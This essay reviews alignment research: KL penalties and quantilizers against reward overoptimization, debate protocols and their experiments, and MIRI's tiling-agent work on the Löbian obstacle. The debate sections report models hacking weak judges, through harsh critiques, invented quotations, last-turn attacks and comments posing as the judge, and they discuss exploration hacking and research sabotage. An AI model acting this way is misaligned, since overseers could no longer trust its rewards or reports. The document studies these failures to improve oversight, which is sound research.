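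Cohen and colleagues proposed a pessimistic imitator as a repair. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the people it imitates behave, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. With high probability the set contains the true hypothesis, in which case the imitator is no more likely than the people to take any other action. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. And if people themselves cause a disaster once in a million times, a budget of 4.6 nats still permits a 38% chance of one.

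### Stricter measures of distance

Another repair is to replace KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. The Rényi divergence of order a is

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{a}\right]$$

As a approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. At a = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the probability ratio under the reference distribution. As a goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which is what a quantilizer caps.

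A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats at every order, since everything it might choose is 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. For a fair comparison, the table shows the highest probability that a policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats can give to the one-in-a-million disaster.

| Order of the divergence | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 38% |
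| 2 (equivalent to chi-squared) | 1% |
| 4 | 0.1% |
| Infinite (the quantilizer's cap) | 0.01% |

Chi-squared regularization also helps with heavy tails. It limits the gain in average proxy score to the square root of the product of the χ² divergence and the score's variance under the reference, so the gain stays finite for the power law above. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a chi-squared divergence to penalize rare situations in insulin dosing.

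*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to Rényi penalties. Its theorems cover tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1 but still lighter than a power law. In such cases, a fixed Rényi budget limits the proxy reward even where a KL budget doesn't. The paper also shows that the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than roughly (log n)^(1/θ). In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to fool a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did.

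A stricter penalty also restricts large increases in the probability of unusually good answers, and it can't correct a bad reference policy. If an imitation causes a disaster far more often than people do, even a quantilizer's cap only limits the risk to a multiple of the imitation's higher risk.

### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

The KL penalty is still standard where the reward comes from a learned model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of RLHF. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a peer-review assistant with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 against a frozen reference model. The stated aim is to prevent overoptimization.

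Developers' use of the penalty varies more where a program can check the answers. RLHF Book notes that they also use it when they train reasoning models on rewards from such checks. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength differs between subjects, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can improve performance. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, includes a KL term in its objective but lists the term's strength as 0.0. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the penalty but weakens it where the original model was uncertain, which worked better than the standard penalty in tests on addition.

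Dropping the penalty makes some sense if a checker is more reliable than a reward model, but it also removes any protection against harms that the checker overlooks. Some evidence also suggests that a KL penalty isn't the best defence even for learned rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left the penalty out of most of its reinforcement-learning runs because it came with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward.

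Elsewhere the penalty mainly keeps training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes models that learn from scratch and have no trusted reference, so the penalty instead limits divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of data. Without the penalty, a standard algorithm's errors increased during training when rewards were rare. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines rewards based on a model's own certainty, which can make the model overconfident and repetitive. A penalty of strength 0.005 slowed this collapse.

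Some developers keep the penalty but repeatedly replace the reference, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps in one stage of training R1. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) models this as a series of rounds in which each round's best policy becomes the next reference. By the formula for π*, every round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales. After m rounds the result is

$$\pi_m(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

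A single round with a penalty of only λ/m would produce the same result. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1% under the original reference and a reward of 1, all other answers earn nothing, and λ is 0.5. The answer's probability rises to 0.7% after one round, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four. Real training stops short of the best policy in each round, so the change would be slower, but the original reference still constrains the policy less after each round.

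Given these practices, the claim that quantilization survives in the KL penalty holds only in some cases. A frozen reference policy preserves the central idea, and developers who use one to keep a policy from exploiting its reward model have much the same reason as Taylor. A penalty against a recent copy of the policy limits only how fast training moves, and setting the penalty to zero removes even that limit. Among common methods, best-of-n comes closest to preserving the guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, but the cap applies to each answer separately. If the reference causes one disaster in a million answers, a service that uses best-of-100 for a million answers could still expect up to 100 disasters.

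## Debate as a computational proof system

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far a system can exploit an imperfect reward. Debate is meant to improve the reward itself. In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about the answer to a question in a zero-sum game, with a human judge deciding who wins. If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, training the systems to win should also train them to be honest, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

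The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library. When the first AI cites the library's documentation, the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

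### What an ideal debate can decide

The 2018 paper treats debate as a problem in complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory different problems require. Its judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Given a written proof, such a judge can confirm a "yes" answer to any problem in the class NP, such as whether a sudoku grid has a solution. The class PSPACE consists of the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It contains every problem in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder ones.

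A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, which could make it far too long to check. In a debate, one debater claims that the first player can win and plays that side, the other plays the replies, and the judge only checks who won. For a question x, the claim is true exactly when

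$$\exists a_1\,\forall b_1 \cdots \exists a_k\,\forall b_k:\; V(x, a_1, b_1, \ldots, a_k, b_k) = 1$$

Here the a's are the first debater's statements, the b's are the second's, and V is the judge's final check. The formula means that there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a next statement, and so on, with the judge accepting at the end. Every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, so a polynomial-time judge can decide any of them if both debaters play optimally. This is the 2018 theorem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting the debaters cross-examine each other extends the result to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long.

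The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This is a strong assumption, because perfect play can require working through exponentially many positions.

Under the same assumption, the judge needs very little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of s logic gates, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take three more bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

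The paper, from February 2026, proves that a judge can decide any problem that efficient debate can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. It also proves that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the question, because all the paths open to a judge who reads ℓ bits together involve fewer than 2^ℓ different bits. But the judge can read so little only because an opponent with unlimited computing power has already found the mistake, and the judge then only has to check a logic gate, which is much easier than judging a disputed piece of evidence.

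### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could exploit this. In experiments with people as debaters, a dishonest debater could break a false claim into parts that contained a mistake neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes illustrated the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that x is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false but not which, so they have to guess which range to challenge. That range is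 then divided into ten, and the process repeats. If the smaller factor could have up to 150 digits, it takes about 150 rounds to narrow the dispute to a single number, and the chance of guessing the right range every time is 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. The honest debater will almost certainly fail to refute the claim, even though both debaters know it is false.

The 2018 theorem is still correct, since a debater with unlimited computing power would factor x, but it doesn't apply to any debater that someone could build.

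### Two repairs

The first repair, doubly-efficient debate, came from Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras in 2023. It guarantees that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters can no longer focus on one branch of an argument and leave the rest unstated; they have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The method therefore covers only problems whose complete arguments are short enough to write down.

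Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, again lets the debaters narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller claims. A *prover* breaks the question into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The next round breaks up that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgment settles the bet.

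To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average of zero. The estimator therefore only needs a reasonable estimate of where the mistake might be, and can do this without finding it.

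A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a sound argument. If a conclusion depends on all ten subclaims, the estimator can claim that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. It then gives each subclaim only a 10% chance of being false but rejects the conclusion with certainty. To rule this out, the theorem requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The argument with ten necessary subclaims has a ρ of 10.

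Let d be the number of levels in the argument. If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns it an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. For every strategy of the prover, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a margin of error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one. Stability matters only for honest arguments. If a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which makes debate less useful but not less safe.

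Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but this holds only if each step has few subclaims. The bound on the effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. The guarantee also applies to the average over many questions, and the right strategy for the estimator depends on what the prover does.

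The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability through conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given what is known about others. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. The difference is large when errors are correlated. In the example with ten necessary subclaims, the dishonest estimator changes each marginal probability by only 10 percentage points. But if the first nine subclaims are true, the tenth must be false, so its conditional probability falls from 100% to zero. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and joined the paper as authors. The core claim, that limited debaters can handle stable arguments, still holds after the correction.

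### Catching a lie one time in four

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. The prover says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the prover has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. A challenger who picks at random from the supposedly supportive papers therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of finding a misdescribed one.

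The chance depends on how large a majority the prover claims. The table shows the chance for 99 papers, at least 50 of which must support the claim.

| Papers said to support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

If the majority is 50 to 49, the challenger might have to check all 50 papers. The protocol instead lets the challenger object that the argument is too sensitive to single errors, and the prover then loses.

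The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. The challenger gives each of the prover's answers a weight t_i of at least zero, and chooses the weights so that

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } B$$

where B is any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. For 66 papers out of 99, each supportive paper gets a weight of 1/17, which gives a ρ of about 3.9. The challenger then picks each answer with probability t_i/ρ.

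If the prover's conclusion is false, correcting all of its false answers would change the conclusion, so those answers form one of the sets B. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate then moves to that false answer, and the same reasoning applies at each of the d levels. A single debate therefore exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

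With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the chance that one debate exposes a lie is 1 in 64, so 300 debates would expose it more than 99% of the time. An honest prover wins every debate, so repetition doesn't hurt it. Checking everything would be much slower, since three levels of 99 subclaims produce about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Unlike the prover-estimator result, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and both sides do best by being honest whatever the other does.

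Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better. If every step has sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, a protocol must ask the human judge at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − δ. For the case above, with a 1% error rate, the minimum is 63 questions. The February result needed far fewer because its challenger already knew where the mistake was, whereas this minimum includes the questions the challenger must ask to find it.

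The lower bound applies if human judgment is a black box, which debaters can consult without knowing how it reaches its answers. All earlier theory of debate made this assumption, and theorists will have to relax it to cover more sensitive arguments. There is a precedent in interactive proofs, where a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of any true PSPACE statement because the protocol uses the internal structure of the computation. But nobody can inspect human judgment the way they can inspect a program's code, and Li and colleagues thought it implausible that the same methods would carry over. They noted that a July 2026 paper does without a second debater when the computation tolerates some wrong answers or the judgments have a simple algebraic structure.

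The protocol excludes ordinary mathematical proofs, because a proof with a hundred necessary steps has a sensitivity of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate only the less exact subclaims.

### Experiments with hidden and visible evidence

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The usual comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. Optimizing debaters to win increased judge accuracy, whereas making consultants more persuasive reduced it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reported higher judge accuracy from training the debaters.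 The researchers first had to retrain the judge, because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text being debated, which suggests that the debaters had been helping partly by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

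Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The gain came mainly from accepting fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

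*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update, added mathematics problems and reported that the judge had to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help. A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to an opponent. That description is fair, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when both sides are trying to win.

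### Training with a critic

The 2018 proposal was about training, which gives debaters many chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. Best-of-n selection imitates this with little compute. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* used ten coding questions and selected the solution that the judge rated highest from up to 20. This made the solutions less accurate, as in other cases of overoptimization, but adding a critic removed the effect.

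In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic to debate competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate than it did with consultancy, but less accurate than it did when trained on the true answers. The judge got worse because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still kept improving, apparently because a correct solution had the best chance of winning. The plotted runs used a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy.

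*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a critique from the model that wrote the solution, now acting as an opponent. They used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one run that trained on them directly.

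| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers, but this was only 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy held steady with a critic, whereas without one it fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the gain in accuracy, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when to stop training. The baseline model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The model trained with a critic no longer showed this behaviour late in training.

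The result depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it got more reward for attacking them.

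Another test used a judge weakened by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. Accuracy was highest with a critique and a rebuttal, lower with a critique alone, and lowest with neither. But the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict learned only slowly, although separate training showed that the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

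### People and AI models as judges

Debate was originally meant for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experimental conditions. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They then read an exchange generated by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic.

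Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a statistically significant change. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison favours debate, but the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

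The results for AI judges were mixed. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges false beliefs and let them deliberate in groups. When all the judges in a group were copies of the same model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In mixed groups, the reverse was true. The same-model result is some evidence against the premise that truth has a natural advantage, although the judges were following instructions about what to believe.

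### How much of the theory the experiments test

None of these experiments tested the theorems directly. The protocols in the theorems break a question into subclaims over several levels and follow one branch to the bottom, where a human makes a judgment. In the experiments, the judge read a few speeches and ruled on the whole answer. No challenger could object that an argument was too sensitive, and no estimator stated probabilities. The mathematics problems were also a poor match for the newer protocols, because a solution usually fails if any one step fails. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' study ruled only on the final answer, so a judge who found a mistake in the reasoning might still have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

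The experiments did test the theorems' assumption that the judge is right about the final claim it is given. In both studies of reinforcement learning, the critic learned to exploit the judge unless something restrained it. A recursive protocol might reduce this problem by giving the judge smaller and clearer questions, but that remains to be shown.

Other theorists have refined the theory, and its general idea has led to training experiments at a major laboratory. Li and colleagues also cite DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system whose large-scale training had one model criticize a proof and another criticize the criticism. They call this "debate-like", but that doesn't show that the system's developers relied on any of the theorems.

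### The assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The developer would train the agent through debate and would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
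2. Debaters who play these strategies give wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction small.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The theorems about debate mostly support the second claim. In 2025 that claim depended on prover-estimator debate, a forthcoming protocol that would avoid obfuscated arguments. That part of the case is now stronger because the researchers have corrected the theorem and the October protocol gives a better guarantee. But both results cover only stable arguments, and nobody knows how much of AI research consists of such arguments.

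The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Honest play could then be the best strategy in theory without being the one the model learns. Buhl and colleagues suggested several possible ways to detect this, such as training one debater further against a fixed opponent to see whether the opponent's reward falls, but they did not know how to get a reliable guarantee.

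The second claim also depends on people judging correctly, often enough, the questions that debates lead to. AI judges can easily fail at this, as they did when the critics won through length or harsh language. Developers would probably still need AI judges to imitate people in most training debates, because human time is expensive.

The fourth claim restricts where a developer could use the argument. Debate limits the share of bad answers but not the damage a single bad answer might do. In the sketch, the agent therefore works in an offline data centre that its developers regularly reset, and a separate copy that talks to the developers can't run code. Buhl and colleagues said nobody could yet make a strong safety argument this way, even for that setting.

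## Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Debate is meant to let a weak judge trust a stronger system's answers. An AI that designs its own replacement has a similar problem, because it must approve a system that may be smarter than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". They asked when an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that reasons as it does. An agent *tiles* if it approves successors that share its goals and its way of deciding, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

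### Why the agent needs proofs

The researchers had in mind an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, a billion rewrites would have a 63% chance of corrupting them. Benja Fallenstein argued in MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) that experiments can't make the risk per rewrite small enough, because nobody can test how a program will behave once it has become far more capable than its testers.

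Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way. If the axioms are true, everything proved from them is also true, however many times the agent rewrites itself. Yudkowsky gave this reason in the post that announced the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), and denied that he was seeking absolute safety.

The agent also can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, so it has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes choices. MIRI called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and announced a technical paper on it in *New report* (2015).

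### The step that fails

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave a compact model of the problem in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust suggests other actions, each with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Building a successor is one of the possible actions.

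Suppose the successor has the same design and checks proofs in a theory T′. Let G(a) mean "action a is at least as good as the fallback". The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action a only if a is the fallback or T′ proves G(a).
2. If T′ proves G(a), then G(a) is true.
3. So whatever the successor does is at least as good as the fallback.

The designers used the same argument when they decided to trust the first agent. But the agent has to prove step 2 inside T, and by Löb's theorem it can't usefully do so if T′ is the same theory as T.

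Löb's theorem applies to any formal theory T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. With □ᴛφ for "T proves φ" and ⊢ for provability, this is

$$\text{if}\quad T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \to \varphi, \quad\text{then}\quad T \vdash \varphi$$

We can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □ᴛφ → φ, and add the axiom "not φ" to T. The larger theory proves that T doesn't prove φ, which is equivalent to the larger theory being consistent. So the larger theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

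Substituting G(a) for φ shows that if T could prove step 2 about its own proofs for every action, it would also prove G(a) for every action. It would thus prove that the fallback is the worst thing the agent could do, and the agent would then approve anything. The Löbian obstacle is that a sound theory T, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), doesn't prove step 2, so this argument can't justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

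The successor's theory T′ has to be weaker than T in some respect, so giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't avoid the obstacle. Step 2 implies that T′ is consistent (let φ be "0 = 1"), and if T′ contained all of T, then T would again have proved its own consistency.

### An agent that trusts itself too much

Adding step 2 as an axiom can lead an agent to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares showed this with an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. The agent can press the button now or leave it for the next moment. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later moment, and nobody ever presses the button.

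This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete the argument for delaying, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents a real mistake, and any way around the obstacle must also prevent it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, also runs into the obstacle. It has a second problem, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, including that it should adopt the best possible policy. It therefore can't rule out that carrying on unchanged would lead to the best possible result, so it can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better.

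### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around the Löbian obstacle is to start with a strong theory and have each successor use a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the descendant uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument.

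Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is right, but only about statements of the form "for all times t, some checkable condition holds". One such condition is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely. The button goal is not of this form, since no finite wait can show that nobody will ever press the button. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the result to agents that discount future rewards in a computable way, but still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

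Parametric polymorphism keeps the descending levels but leaves their number, κ, unspecified. The agent and its successor both reason about the same unknown κ, so the successor doesn't have to start from a lower number. A participant in the 2014 discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* said that such an agent can always tile and never discovers anything about κ. The same participant noted that the agents known to tile either accepted any plan that was good enough or only improved on a fallback. Neither kind maximizes utility. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extended the results for the second kind to environments described by causal graphs with a particular structure.

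Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried replacing proofs with probabilities. Their system assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence and can determine its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but not exactly. This margin avoids the usual paradoxes. For example, a sentence that is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below 50% gets a probability of exactly 50%, and the system can't determine whether the actual figure is slightly lower. Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox recurs in this system in almost the same form, which suggests that the problem comes from self-trust and not from formal proof alone.

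Later MIRI work let agents that reason with probabilities represent themselves using a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that predicts the output of any computation, including ones that consult it. But an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do doesn't need Vingean reflection. MIRI's researchers also had hopes for logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

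### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein worried that people who studied only the theory would misjudge which parts would be hard to engineer. So Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge built a working version in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a copy of the logic, "inner HOL", inside the ordinary "outer HOL". Earlier work had proved that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in all models of it. Fallenstein and Kumar added about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script to construct a model in which inner statements have the same meaning as their outer counterparts. Outer HOL can then conclude φ from the fact that inner HOL proves φ.

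Because of Gödel's theorem, this requires an extra assumption. Outer HOL assumes that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. Inner HOL can't use the same assumption, so the method works only once.

To repeat it, Fallenstein and Kumar used a technique called model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version, including a new replacement mechanism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system accepts version v only with a proof in inner HOL that L(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in outer HOL that if such a proof exists, then

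$$L(t+1) \to \mathrm{Safe}(t, v) \quad\text{for every } t$$

Suppose someone has verified the original system apart from its replacement mechanism. The system is then safe for t + 1 updates if every version it might accept is safe for t updates, and by the formula, L(t + 1) is enough for this. Each update uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to cover, so later versions can use the same argument. The system's operators still have to assume L(t) for every t, which follows from a stronger axiom that set theorists often study.

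The implementation got as far as this reflection principle. Fallenstein and Kumar left its use in an actual self-modifying system for future work, and MIRI announced that a grant from the Future of Life Institute would fund the next step, toy agents that reason by model polymorphism inside HOL. The work revealed difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory, mostly with how HOL handles types. They also pointed to Milawa, a theorem prover that already let users replace its entire proof checker if they proved that the new checker accepted nothing the old one couldn't prove. This is a practical form of safe self-replacement, but it rules out successors with stronger logic.

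### Was it the right problem?

Yudkowsky's announcement led to a long argument about whether this work mattered. Jonah Sinick wrote in the comments that he saw perhaps ten billion possible models of AI, and thought work on any one of them was very unlikely to prove relevant. He preferred to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. He guessed that it would have many interacting modules and no mathematically defined utility function.

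Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a method isn't a chess computer, but anyone who can't describe even that doesn't understand the game. He also thought that mathematical ideas carry over between designs, and that researchers could learn from a precise failure what to fix. Fallenstein's reason for not waiting was more practical. Too little time might remain once the design was known, though Fallenstein admitted that this was risky.

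The chess comparison is reasonable if the formal problem is a simplified version of the real one, but Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could be sure it is. An agent that reasons by proof could face an obstacle that other agents don't.

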